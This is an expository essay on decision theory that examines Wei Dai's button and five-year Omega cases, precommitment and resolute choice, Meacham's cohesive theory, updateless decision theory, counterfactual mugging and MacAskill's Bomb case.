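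The calculation assumes that Omega is equally good at recognizing people who will press and people who will not. An overall success rate would not be enough, because if 99 people in 100 refuse, a predictor who always guesses "will not press" is right 99% of the time without being able to tell the two groups apart. Refusing is attractive because Omega can mistakenly predict that a refuser will press. If Omega never made that mistake, pressing would be the better policy, even if Omega often failed to recognize people who would press.

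An agent can escape in the same way by acting unpredictably. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* considers an agent who can decide by tossing a coin whose result the predictor cannot foresee. Suppose you toss such a coin at the button, and Omega can only guess, predicting a press half the time. With H = 1 and F = 99, tossing the coin is worth about 62.6, compared with 50.5 for pressing when the predictor is perfect. The advantage disappears if Omega can also foresee the toss.

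### Whether the cases share one structure

Dai claims that the decision at the button has the same structure as the later self's decision in the five-year case. This holds only under some assumptions. If the predictor is perfect, then q, R and N match exactly in the two cases once H replaces y and F replaces V. Someone who compares policies in advance, or who follows EDT on the day, therefore has no reason to treat the cases differently.

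A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) treats the two cases differently even when Omega is a perfect predictor. She is indifferent in the five-year case but refuses to press the button, because only the button can cause anything.

The two cases also differ for everyone once Omega can be wrong. The chance of reaching the choice is still the same in both, (1 + p)/2 for the late option and 1 − p/2 for the early one. But a later self who chooses "one minute" after Omega has wrongly waited must still face the coin the next day, whereas a person who refuses to press after Omega has wrongly predicted a press never faces destruction.

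The button case would lose both differences if, after heads and a prediction of pressing, the device destroyed the Earth today whether or not you pressed. Refusing would then save no one, so a follower of CDT would be indifferent, and pressing would be the better policy whenever p is above 1/2. In Dai's version, the more the future is worth compared with the past, the more accurate the predictor must be for the argument for pressing to work. The argument for the late date in the five-year case has no such requirement.

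### Whether a predicted choice is a choice

A person at the button who has not seen the coin could still either press or not press, even if the predictor is perfect. A perfect predictor rules out only heads without a press, one of the four combinations of coin and choice. The commenter who thought that a perfect predictor leaves nothing to decide had assumed that the coin landed heads.

The same commenter offered a comparison with prophecy: if a perfect predictor says that you are the Chosen One, you will save the universe whether you set out on a quest or lie in bed reading magazines. This repeats the exam student's mistake, because a correct prediction that you will save the universe does not mean that you would save it even if you stayed in bed. If going on the quest is the only way to save it, the predictor has foreseen that you will go, and your deliberation is part of what makes the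 prediction true.

Another commenter replied that a choice can have a significant probability given everything you know apart from the prediction. Everitt and colleagues impose a related requirement, that their agents give every available action a nonzero probability. Without it, a follower of EDT could not work out what an action would reveal, because P(s | a) is undefined when P(a) = 0.

The objection therefore has some force in a different case, where Omega shows you that the coin fell heads and you are certain that its predictions are perfect. You must then assign probability 0 to refusing, so EDT does not define a value for refusing that you could compare with the value of pressing. CDT still defines one, because its formula does not condition on your refusing. The difficulty does not arise in Dai's version, because you have not seen the coin.

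The conflict between the selves also does not require a perfect predictor. It persists in the five-year case when Omega is wrong one time in ten, and at the button with F = 99H when Omega is wrong one time in a thousand. At those error rates, some people act against Omega's prediction, so the objection that the outcome is already certain no longer applies.

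## Whether a rational agent should precommit

Two pieces of advice might follow from Dai's charge of time inconsistency. The first is to bind yourself in advance, if you can, by doing something now that will make your later self choose "five years". The second is to choose "five years" when the day comes even if you made no such arrangement. Hardly anyone disputes the first. But Dai thinks "five years" is the right choice for the later self whether or not she has made any arrangement, so he needs the second, which is much harder to defend. If someone should have made an arrangement, such as booking a table at a restaurant, but didn't, that gives her no reason to act as though she had.

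### Binding in the first minute

The argument for binding yourself in the five-year case has three premises:

- You can do something that makes your later self certain, or at least more likely, to choose "five years".
- You can do it early enough for Omega's prediction to reflect it.
- It costs less than it gains.

If the next five years are again worth 5 and the rest of the future 1000, binding yourself gains up to 2.5, the difference between 505 and 502.5. A promise that only shifts the odds gains less. For example, one that raises your chance of choosing "five years" from 20% to 70% gains half as much, 1.25.

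Followers of CDT and EDT both accept this argument. A follower of CDT accepts it because binding herself affects what Omega will predict, and therefore when it throws the coin. A follower of EDT accepts it because having bound herself is evidence of a better date for the throw. Once Omega has made its prediction, binding can no longer affect it, so a follower of CDT no longer has a reason to bind herself. A follower of EDT still has one until the minute is up.

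After the first minute, she wants the opposite. Suppose Omega throws the coin in secret and she is alive in the second minute. She can already reason as the survivor does almost five years later: if she is going to choose "one minute", humanity has survived the coin throw. She would now pay to bind herself to choosing "one minute". Any useful preparation of her later self therefore has to happen in the first minute, although the choice is almost five years away, and it has to withstand her own attempts to undo it from then on.

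The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on dynamic choice describes several ways of binding a later self. A worker who keeps failing to save can join a scheme that pays part of her wages into a retirement fund and penalises withdrawals. If she hates breaking promises, she can promise a friend that she will save. Odysseus had his companions tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Derek Parfit imagined a robber who threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. Moe takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, then tells the robber to go ahead and shoot them because he loves them. Threats no longer work on Moe, so the robber gains nothing by carrying them out.

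On the day, an EDT survivor in the five-year case prefers "one minute" by 500, so only a penalty larger than that would change her choice. A penalty of 600 would work, and she would never incur it. A penalty of 400 would be worse than none, because she would still choose "one minute" and incur the penalty if she survived, which lowers her prospects from 502.5 to 302.5. A follower of CDT is indifferent on the day, so a penalty only has to outweigh any small bribe she is offered, such as the cup of coffee.

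### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Suppose that in the first minute three people want the late date, and each could bind herself at a cost of 1. The naive and sophisticated choosers both follow EDT on the day.

| Chooser | In the first minute | On the day | Prospects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | Plans to choose "five years", expects to do so, and does not bind herself | Chooses "one minute" | 502.5, though she thinks they are 505 |
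| **Sophisticated** | Foresees that she would choose "one minute", and pays to bind herself | Chooses "five years" because she has to | 504 |
| **Resolute** | Plans to choose "five years" and does not bind herself | Chooses "five years" because she planned to | 505 |

The naive chooser sincerely intends to follow her plan, but this does not help her because Omega predicts what she will choose, not what she now intends. If nobody can bind herself, the sophisticated chooser has the same prospects as the naive one (502.5), and the only difference is that she knows it. The resolute chooser does best, and she needs no commitment device.

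The resolute chooser follows a different rule from EDT, rather than following EDT with unusual willpower. Meacham (2010) explains why in *Binding and Its Consequences*, by distinguishing two senses in which an agent might be able to bind herself. She might have extra acts available, each leading directly to the result that some plan would have produced, or she might have the strength of mind to carry out whatever she plans. Strength of mind does not help someone who always follows EDT, because choosing "five years" on the day would mean that she had stopped following it. The resolute chooser therefore needs a reason for thinking that her own rule is the right one.

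### The hitchhiker and the toxin

A well-known case that goes back to Parfit shows why someone might want to precommit. You are stranded in the desert without money. A driver who is very good at reading faces will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him $100 when you get there. Suppose your life is worth $1,000,000 to you and the driver is right 99% of the time, both about people who will pay and about people who won't. The expected value is then 0.99 × $999,900 = $989,901 for someone who will pay and 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 for someone who won't.

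In the desert, followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to pay. In town, if they care only about their life and their money, both refuse, because the driver has already rescued them and paying neither causes the rescue nor gives them any further evidence of it. As in the five-year case, anyone who survives to make the choice prefers the policy that looked worse in advance.

Most of us feel that we should pay the driver, but this may have little to do with decision theory, since he has done us a great service and we may have promised him the money. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, involves no such debt. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon.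 You need not drink it to get the money. He forbids you to arrange penalties for yourself or hire a hypnotist.

The money will be in your account hours before it is time to drink. By then you will have no reason to drink, and you can foresee this at midnight. It seems you cannot intend to do something you are confident you will not do, so you may be unable to earn the million, even though you would happily be ill for a day to get it. A sophisticated chooser gets nothing, while a resolute chooser gets the million and a day of illness. A naive chooser might do best, since she could sincerely intend to drink, collect the money and then change her mind. She can profit because the billionaire pays for an intention, whereas Omega and a perfectly accurate driver respond to what she will actually do.

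David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that drinking the toxin is rational. On their view, a rational person follows the way of deliberating that best serves her concerns, even when a different act would serve them better, because someone who always picks the best act does badly when others reward her for what she is going to do. If she did well to adopt the plan of drinking, she is rationally required to carry it out. The same argument supports the late date, since a way of deliberating that leads to "five years" is better to have in advance.

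Many philosophers find it absurd to drink the toxin when the money is already in the bank, and they count this result against Gauthier and McClennen. Moe's case suggests why the argument for resolve might fail. He did well to take the drug, but it does not follow that he was rational when he told the robber to shoot. Similarly, a person may benefit from being disposed to drink the toxin even if drinking it is irrational. A defender of resolve can answer that Moe has lost his wits, whereas the resolute person can explain why she is keeping to her plan. But her explanation refers to a benefit she already has, and her critics deny that this gives her a reason to drink now.

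Michael Bratman defends a more moderate kind of resolve. He thinks a planner should consider how she will see matters when the plan is complete, and should usually avoid changes she will regret. This helps the worker who keeps putting off saving, because she will regret it when she retires, but it does not help in the five-year case. If the later self chooses "one minute" and Omega is perfect, the throw is over and humanity is safe, so she has nothing to regret.

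Bratman also believes there is some rational pressure to keep a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. This is more useful, at least to a follower of CDT who is indifferent on the day. If she decides on "five years" before Omega makes its prediction, her plan can break the tie, and Omega can foresee that it will. Once someone offers her coffee for choosing "one minute", however, she has a reason to abandon the plan, and a tie-breaking principle no longer determines her choice.

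### Whether the loss counts against the theory

A follower of EDT who cannot bind herself has worse prospects than she could have had, and knows it. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that such losses are not the fault of the decision theory. One of their cases is Satan's Apple, which Meacham works through.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers Eve the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered her every piece by the end of the second minute. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10. Eve thinks her choice about one piece has no bearing on her choice about any other.

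When Satan offers the first piece, she reasons that taking it cannot affect whether she is expelled, because that depends only on whether she takes infinitely many of the others. She therefore gains ½ by taking it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have given her 0. If she could have bound herself at the start to take only the first ten pieces, she would have had about 0.999 and stayed in Eden.

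Followers of both CDT and EDT fall into this trap unless they can bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Meacham generalizes their view into the principle that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. On this principle, Dai's charge of time inconsistency does not count against EDT in the five-year case. The survivor who chooses "one minute" is reasoning correctly, and she lacked only a way to bind herself in the first minute.

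Meacham rejects the principle, partly because it answers a question about one situation by describing another. He compares the principle with a defence of CDT in Death in Damascus. In this case, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people very reliably, is waiting in the city where she expects him. If he follows CDT, then whichever city he decides on, he will think he would do better in the other. Some of CDT's defenders reply that he could toss a coin, which gives him a 50% chance of surviving if Death cannot foresee how it lands. But if he has no such coin, he still needs to know where to go. Likewise, if a theory leads Eve to ruin when she cannot bind herself, it does so even if she would have done well with the ability to bind herself.

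We might excuse the theory if every other theory led to the same loss, since nobody can demand the impossible. Meacham agrees, but he shows that a different rule avoids the loss. His "cohesive" decision theory considers complete strategies, which specify what to do in every decision problem the agent might face. In its evidential version, it values a strategy at

the sum of P₀(w | strategy) × U₀(w) over every possible world w,

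where P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. At each point she does what the best strategy prescribes there. If P₀ describes what she believed in the first minute of the five-year case, she chooses "five years", because that strategy is worth 505. She needs no rope, and she need not have made any plan at the time. The rule simply tells her to do what she would have bound herself to do.

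This answers the claim that the loss is unavoidable. It also shows an awkward feature of EDT, which Meacham discusses as self-recommendation. If a follower of EDT uses it in the first minute to compare decision rules for the day of the choice, she finds that always saying "five years" is worth more than following EDT. Yet she has none of the usual reasons to distrust her later self, since her values will not change, she will revise her beliefs correctly, and she does not expect to make a mistake.

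Meacham does not claim that this refutes EDT or CDT. A theory can have a defect and still be the best available, and his own rule has strange results too. Someone following it would take only the normally opaque box in Newcomb's problem, even if both boxes were transparent and they could see the extra $1,000.

### Managing a choice that you can predict

Meacham's rule also gives a strange result for an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at her local bar if she stayed sober, but who believes she will drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so the rule implies that she should go, even though she expects to fail. Someone in the five-year case could make a similar mistake by refusing a way of binding herself that has only a small downside, on the grounds that her later self should choose "five years" without it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that her resolve will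 fail, binding gains her 0.25 in expectation, and she should accept it if the downside is smaller than that.

But it can seem evasive to plan around your own future choice as if it were outside your control. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, considers someone who would like to phone her mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel if she does, so she sends an email instead. The philosopher Berislav Marušić would object that she should decide whether to be cruel instead of predicting it, since the choice is hers. White replies that the daughter can admit the choice is hers and accept full responsibility for what she would say, while still thinking that no decision she makes now will settle how she speaks once her mother starts asking about her love life.

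Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi make a narrower point about prediction. If you are deciding whether to get up, the fact that you will probably stay in bed is no reason to do either, because the decision is still yours to make. White accepts this, but notes that it applies only to the choice you are making now, so the earlier self can still predict what the later self will say to Omega and plan accordingly.

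White concludes that you may settle for second best because you expect to fail, but only for reasons that do not conflict with doing what would be best. The woman who sends an email meets this condition because she is trying to spare her mother's feelings, which is also why it would be best to phone and be kind. Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, does not meet it. He expects to betray a friend's confidence sooner or later, so he does it now, while it will impress the popular crowd. He acts for the sake of popularity, which he would have to give up to be a loyal friend.

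Binding yourself to "five years" passes this test. The best course would be for your later self to choose the late date without being bound. Giving something up to bind her is second best, but you would do it to give everyone five more years if the coin lands heads, which the best course would also do. If you instead expected to choose "one minute" anyway, and so accepted a lifetime's supply of coffee for binding yourself to it today, you would be reasoning like Pierre.

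Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that prediction and decision can coexist even when the prediction is certain. You might trust a close friend who tells you that you will decide to adopt a child, and still have to work your way to the decision. She thinks deciding is pointless when the outcome does not depend on you, whether or not you are certain of it. If you have a 30% chance of developing a genetic illness and nothing you do will change that, you should plan around it. By this standard, the later self in the five-year case should treat the date of the throw as she would the illness, because her answer cannot change the date, even though she does not know it. In the first minute, before Omega made its prediction, she could still affect the date.

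Hieronymi nevertheless sees a defect in anyone who has to plan around her own bad decisions. Such a person cannot count on her later self to do what she now thinks best, which Hieronymi regards as an ordinary kind of weakness of will. Tying yourself to the mast is a good way to cope with this weakness, but it would be better not to need to. This seems to favour the resolute chooser over the sophisticated one.

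But White and Hieronymi are mostly concerned with people who expect to go wrong. The woman on the phone would know that she should not be cruel, but an EDT survivor who chooses "one minute" thinks she is choosing well and has evidence that her earlier self lacked. We can call her choice a failure only if we have already decided that she should act as if she had bound herself. These arguments establish at most that her earlier self may treat her as someone to manage.

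### The button, with nobody to bind

Advice to precommit comes a million years too late for someone already at the button, which is why one commenter on *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* thought the button case differed from the five-year case. The commenter compared the five-year case to Newcomb's problem and the button to "Solomon" problems, in which a hidden condition both inclines people towards an act and produces the outcome associated with it. The comparison to Solomon problems is not quite right, since Omega predicts your choice at the button just as it does in Newcomb's problem, but the two cases do differ in timing.

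Being able to bind yourself from birth would not help. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor acts before the agent is born. A follower of CDT takes both boxes there even if she can bind herself, because nothing she does can affect the prediction. A follower of EDT can still bind herself to take one box before she learns what is inside. In the button case she has no such opportunity, because she has always known that the Earth was not destroyed a million years ago. Let H be the value of human history so far and F the value of the future. At every moment of her life, she values refusing at H + F and pressing at only H + F/2, so if she could bind herself, she would make sure that she never pressed.

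The defence by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne therefore does not apply. It excuses losses that occur only when agents cannot bind themselves, and people who refuse to press would refuse whether or not they could bind themselves. But these people may not need the defence. Meacham considers an agent whose first beliefs already include what is in Newcomb's boxes. If she follows EDT, she takes both boxes and ends up poor, but she never expected to do better by taking one. The person at the button is in the same position, since pressing is the better policy only from a point of view she never had.

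Resolve gives her no reason to press either. Gauthier and McClennen tell people to carry out plans they were right to adopt, and nobody adopted a plan of pressing before Omega made its prediction. Pressing would also demand far more of her than resolve demands in the other cases. A resolute follower of CDT gives up a cup of coffee in the five-year case, $100 in town, and a day's health in the toxin case. Someone who is sure to press the button has an even chance of destroying the Earth by doing so.

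Meacham's rule does not require an earlier plan, so it could still favour pressing, depending on which probabilities count as initial. She refuses if they are the first she ever held, since those were already conditional on the Earth's survival, but presses if they are the ones she should have held with no evidence at all. Readers of *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* disagreed along similar lines. One wrote that what he might have wanted to commit to before the universe began had little relevance to what he should call bad news now. Another replied that updateless decision theories evaluate the situation from exactly that standpoint to reach the best decision at any time "without needing to precommit in advance".

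## Choosing by policy when nothing was committed in advance

Dai never planned to press the button, and nothing binds him to, yet he thinks he should. His reason comes from updateless decision theory, which he had proposed eight months earlier in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Someone who follows this theory picks the policy that is best by the probabilities she held before her observations, then does what that policy prescribes for her situation. LessWrong describes her as acting as if she had made every commitment she would have liked to make, without having to think of them all beforehand. Meacham published a very similar theory, cohesive theory, a year after Dai's post.

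### The procedure

Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014) reduces the theory to a few ingredients:

- possible worlds, each with a prior probability P(w);
- situations in which the agent might have to choose;
- the actions open to her in each situation;
- policies, each of which assigns one action to every situation;
- an outcome for every combination of a world and a policy;
- a utility for every outcome.

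If U(w, policy) is the utility of the outcome that a policy leads to in world w, the agent picks the policy with the highest

sum of P(w) × U(w, policy) over every possible world w.

She then follows it, whatever she observes.

The button case has two worlds, one for each side of the coin. It has one situation, in which Omega shows you the button, so there are only two policies. As before, H is the value of human history so far, F is the value of the future, and Omega never errs.

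| Policy | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Press if shown the button** | H | H + F | H + F/2 |
| **Refuse if shown the button** | 0 | H + F | (H + F)/2 |

Pressing is better if H is positive. This result depends on the cell with the 0, where the Earth perished a million years ago and nobody ever sees the button. An updateless chooser at the button knows that this did not happen and can use that knowledge to form beliefs about the world, but she still counts the cell when she decides what to do.

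The list of worlds must not include Omega's prediction, because the prediction depends on the policy. If we listed "heads, and Omega predicted a press" as a world with a fixed probability, refusing would save the Earth in that world and lose nothing in the others, so we would get CDT's answer again. The list can include whether Omega predicts correctly, provided that Omega is equally accurate about both policies. With H = 1 and F = 99, the updateless chooser then also refuses if Omega's accuracy is below 100/101, the threshold worked out earlier.

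A commenter asked Fallenstein what happens if Omega decides to toss a coin because of something the agent does, since the method seems to assume that chance events are settled before anyone acts. The method can still be applied to the five-year case, even though the date of the toss depends on the later self's predicted choice. The coin has the same odds on both dates, so "heads" and "tails" can serve as the two worlds. Choosing "five years" is still the better policy, so the updateless later self chooses it and agrees with her earlier self.

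### Why evidence still counts

Despite the name, an "updateless" agent's policy can depend on evidence in as much detail as you like. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an agent must state the probability that the next ball will be red, and she gets a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to answer with the proportion of red balls among those left. If the first ball is red, she then answers 4/9, the same answer she would get by updating.

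The two methods agree here because what she says after drawing a red ball affects her score only in worlds where she draws a red ball. Suppose that the same is true of every situation, so that what she does there matters only in the worlds where the situation arises. The big sum then splits into a separate part for each situation, and she can choose the best action a for each one by maximising

the sum of P(w) × U(w, a) over the worlds in which that situation arises.

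Dividing this by the total probability of those worlds turns the prior probabilities into updated ones without changing which action is best. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella will therefore make the same choice whether or not she is updateless. At the button, the sum does not split into separate parts, because a policy of refusing also affects the outcome in a world where nobody gets to refuse.

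### Counterfactual mugging

The usual example involves money rather than a catastrophe. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails.

| Policy | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
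| **Pay when asked** | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| **Refuse when asked** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying only makes you $100 poorer.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. You can't sign a contract in advance to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refuse Omega, because you learn about the game only after the coin has landed. You will never meet Omega again, so you can't earn a reputation for paying. You also can't take comfort in a copy of you collecting the money in another branch of a quantum universe, because Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in practically all branches.

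Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse to pay once they know the coin landed tails, though both would have agreed earlier to commit to paying. According to LessWrong, a follower of EDT would agree at any time before she learns how the coin landed. A follower of CDT would agree only before Omega collects the information about her that it uses for its prediction. Both might also pay after learning the coin landed tails if they thought they could be a simulation inside Omega's prediction.

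In the mugging, the chance that Omega asks you for $100 is one half whatever your policy, but your policy affects how well off you are if Omega doesn't ask. In the button case, by contrast, your policy affects whether you ever exist to see the button.

One commenter defended paying by imagining that Omega turns up and says it would have given you $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that you would refuse. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. If you want to be that sort of person, the commenter argued, "when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X". Another reader objected that this describes someone who could still win, whereas you have already lost the coin toss.

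One reader offered a more everyday comparison. A prize van arrives while you are out, with two $100 tickets left, one of them worth $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you, it loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would feel they owe him the money. But we can't infer much about Omega from this, because Bob is a friend you will keep seeing, and nothing in the story suggests he would have kept a winning ticket from someone unwilling to pay for a losing one.

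A third commenter invented No-mega, who is as reliable as Omega but gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and otherwise contains Omega, who then plays the usual game. Before anyone opens the box, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

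Other readers thought No-mega was irrelevant because Nesov's case contains only Omega. But meeting Omega is an observation, and an updateless chooser is not supposed to reweigh the possible worlds after an observation. How much No-mega matters to her depends on how likely each being is under the prior she uses.

### Why the agent must compare whole policies

In Dai's first version of the theory, the agent chose the action in her current situation that had the highest expected utility by her prior, rather than comparing whole policies. Dai later noticed that someone who chooses this way can fail to coordinate with herself.

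A small game described on LessWrong illustrates the problem. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows you how it landed, and lets you choose between $10 and $20. She also simulates what you would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices differ, you get nothing.

| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | You get |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
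| $10 | $20 | $0 |

Anyone who compares the four policies picks the first. But suppose you see heads, consider only what to do on heads, and think you would choose $10 on tails with probability r. If your choice now tells you nothing about what you would do on tails, then choosing $10 is worth 10r and choosing $20 is worth 20 × (1 − r), so you will choose $10 if r is above 2/3. The same reasoning would lead you to choose $10 on tails, so your prediction comes true and you get $10 less than you would under the first policy.

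The button case has only one situation, so both versions of the theory favour pressing.

### Paying a dollar for nothing

Some defenders of paying Omega argue that people who refuse are open to exploitation. Suppose Omega charges $1 to take part in the counterfactual mugging and collects it before tossing the coin. A naive chooser, who does not foresee that she will refuse, thinks the game is worth $4,950 and pays the dollar. If the coin lands tails, she refuses to hand over the $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her nothing because it predicted her refusal. Either way she loses a dollar that she could have kept by declining to play.

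A sophisticated chooser avoids this because she knows that she would refuse, so she values the game at nothing and declines to enter. She misses a chance to make $4,949 on average, but nobody can take a dollar from her this way. The argument therefore works against people who misjudge what they will do, and followers of CDT or EDT need not make that mistake.

Dai replies that, before learning how the coin landed, the sophisticated chooser would still make herself someone who pays if she could. She is already consistent in one sense, because she never makes a plan that she later abandons. But if she could choose any decision theory, she would not choose the one she has, and Dai considers this a clearer statement of what is wrong with it.

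Her defenders can answer that Moe, too, did well to become a different kind of agent, though the drug did not make him more rational. But the drug helped Moe only because it made him irrational, whereas Omega pays anyone it expects to hand over the $100, whatever their reasons. This difference makes the comparison less damaging to Dai, but it does not settle whether handing over the money is a mistake.

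A variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma has no entrance fee to decline. Omega asks you for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. A follower of CDT refuses on both sides, because paying now cannot bring about the reward, and she gets nothing. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 on either side. (A follower of EDT may pay as well, if she takes her choice as evidence of what she would have done on the other side.)

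This variant is good evidence that it can be beneficial to care what you would have done in a situation that never arose. But it supports less than Dai needs, because the person who always pays ends up richer in the world she is actually in. In the original mugging, someone who refuses on tails keeps the $100 that someone who pays loses, and in the button case, someone who presses after heads loses the Earth.

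### Hanson and the view from before the universe

Hanson was the reader who dismissed commitments made before the universe began. In a comment on *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, he described himself as "stuck in ordinary decision theory, with less than universal values". He wrote that he mostly looks for information that will help him make choices now to assist himself and his descendants, given what he already knows about them.

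This objection is serious because a decision belongs to a particular person at a particular time, with particular wants and knowledge. Nobody wanted or knew anything before the universe began. Even if we imagine a being who did, with Hanson's values but none of his knowledge, we still have to explain why Hanson should take its advice when he knows more.

The reader who replied to Hanson by endorsing the view from before the universe restated the theory without defending it. Dai answered that ordinary decision theory has obvious flaws, and that we should admit it is less than ideal even if humans cannot help being stuck in it. His answer is only as strong as the cases meant to show those flaws. The cases involving a dollar or a wish to rewrite oneself concern people who do not yet know how the coin landed, whereas Hanson already knows that the Earth survived.

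Hanson mentions both his limited values and what he already knows, but only the knowledge gives him a reason to refuse. Suppose he cares only about his own life so far, worth h to him, and the future of himself and his descendants, worth f. A policy of pressing is then worth h + f/2 to him and refusing is worth (h + f)/2, so pressing is still better as long as he is glad to have lived. He can reject Dai's conclusion only by insisting that once he knows he exists, worlds where he never existed should no longer affect his choice.

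### Selfish values

A commenter on *SUDT* showed how the utilities could express that insistence. Fallenstein's example has only two outcomes, one good for humanity and one bad. The commenter also distinguished whether a good or bad future happens in the chooser's own world or in another, and supposed that the chooser cares only about his own. Once Omega tells him how the coin landed, he does whatever is best for the world he is in and has no reason to sacrifice anything for benefits elsewhere.

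The first of Fallenstein's two replies is that a decision theory takes people's values as given, so if someone truly does not care about worlds he isn't in, an updateless theory also implies that he should refuse. This is fair, but then we can't work out from the theory alone whether to pay Omega.

The second reply concerns the suspicion that most of us secretly have such values. We can represent them by giving the same utility, k, to every outcome that the self now choosing is not there to experience. In the counterfactual mugging, this gives the same result as updating, because the heads half of the calculation is k for both policies and cancels out. But Fallenstein pointed out that this fails when your decision determines whether you exist, because the result then depends on k.

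Selfishness can explain why someone keeps the $100, but it is a poor explanation of why someone refuses to press the button. H and F now stand for the value to you of your own past and future. Pressing is worth H + F/2, as before, while refusing is worth k/2 + (H + F)/2. Refusing is better only if k is greater than H, which means preferring never to have existed to having lived until today. To get exactly the values that a follower of EDT uses at the button, you would have to set k at H + F and regard never existing as just as good as your whole life, past and future. Few people who refuse to press would give that as their reason.

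Dai commented under Fallenstein's post that he was no longer sure his theory handled counterfactual mugging correctly, because the theory does not fit ordinary selfishness. If you copy a selfish human, each copy will care more about itself than about the other. Two copies of an updateless agent will instead agree on how to weigh the first copy's interests against the second's, because they assign utilities to whole worlds, with no special place for "me".

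Another reader doubted that an agent able to rewrite itself could stay selfish. Before being copied, the agent would want both future copies to pursue whatever it cared about at that time, so it would seem to have a reason to remove their selfishness. Dai replied that the agent might value being selfish, or that selfish copies might find some other way to cooperate. He thought it would be hard to argue that updateless decision theory must be right until we understand whether selfishness is a mistake.

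### Accepting a known loss

The theory looks least attractive in the philosopher Will MacAskill's Bomb case. In one version, you are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover your home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. Omega, now long dead, put the bomb there because it predicted that you would take the right-hand box if you saw a bomb in the left. If it had predicted that you would take the left-hand box even then, it would have put nothing in it. Omega's predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times.

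Updateless choice compares policies, even when you can see the bomb and taking the glitter seems clearly better. If your policy is to take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb, you will almost certainly spend hours cleaning. If your policy is to take the left-hand box, you will almost certainly find it empty and escape both fates, with one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to death. If the cleaning is as bad for you as losing $100, updateless choice therefore requires you to take the box with the bomb in it, unless burning to death is worse for you than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

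This violates the principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each option will give you, you should choose the one that gives you most. Paying Omega on tails also violates it, but costs only $100. In Fallenstein's version of counterfactual mugging, everyone's lives are at stake. A biased coin had a 1/1000 chance of landing heads, and it did. Omega now lets you choose between H, after which it will create a benevolent AI, and T, after which it will destroy the world. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have created the AI if it predicted that you would choose T on heads, and destroyed the world if it predicted H. A policy of choosing T therefore gives humanity a 999/1000 chance of survival, compared with 1/1000 for choosing H. Fallenstein accepts that you should choose T, even though you know that it will destroy the world.

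Defenders reply that we are looking at the policy in the one case where it goes wrong. People often benefit from having a policy even though following it sometimes only harms them. LessWrong gives the example of Alice, who threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. After a theft, revenge can only add to her losses, so a follower of CDT would let it go. But suppose that Alice loses 10 from a theft and another 50 from taking revenge, and that Bob steals with probability 0.01 from people who take revenge and 0.9 from people who don't. Her average loss is then 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 if her policy is to take revenge, and 0.9 × 10 = 9 if her policy is to let thefts go.

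Alice has a future in which a reputation for revenge might be useful. The last person in the universe has no such future, and nobody else benefits if she takes the bomb. The left-hand box is empty only for people she might have been. The argument stalls here because a defender thinks the policy is good partly because of what would have happened to her in those other possibilities, while a critic thinks she should disregard them once she sees the bomb.

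Some defenders add that anyone who takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem has already rejected the spirit of Guaranteed Payoffs, because a friend who could see inside both boxes would always tell you to take the extra $1,000. But someone who follows EDT can answer that she doesn't know what her friend knows, and that her choice is still evidence about the million. So she can give up the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and still avoid the bomb.

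When a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* replaced the $100 payment with the murder of 15 people, someone answered that you would be more likely to have gone mad than to have met Omega. This is excellent practical advice, but another reader complained that it evades the objection to the theory, because the case stipulates that you know what is going on.

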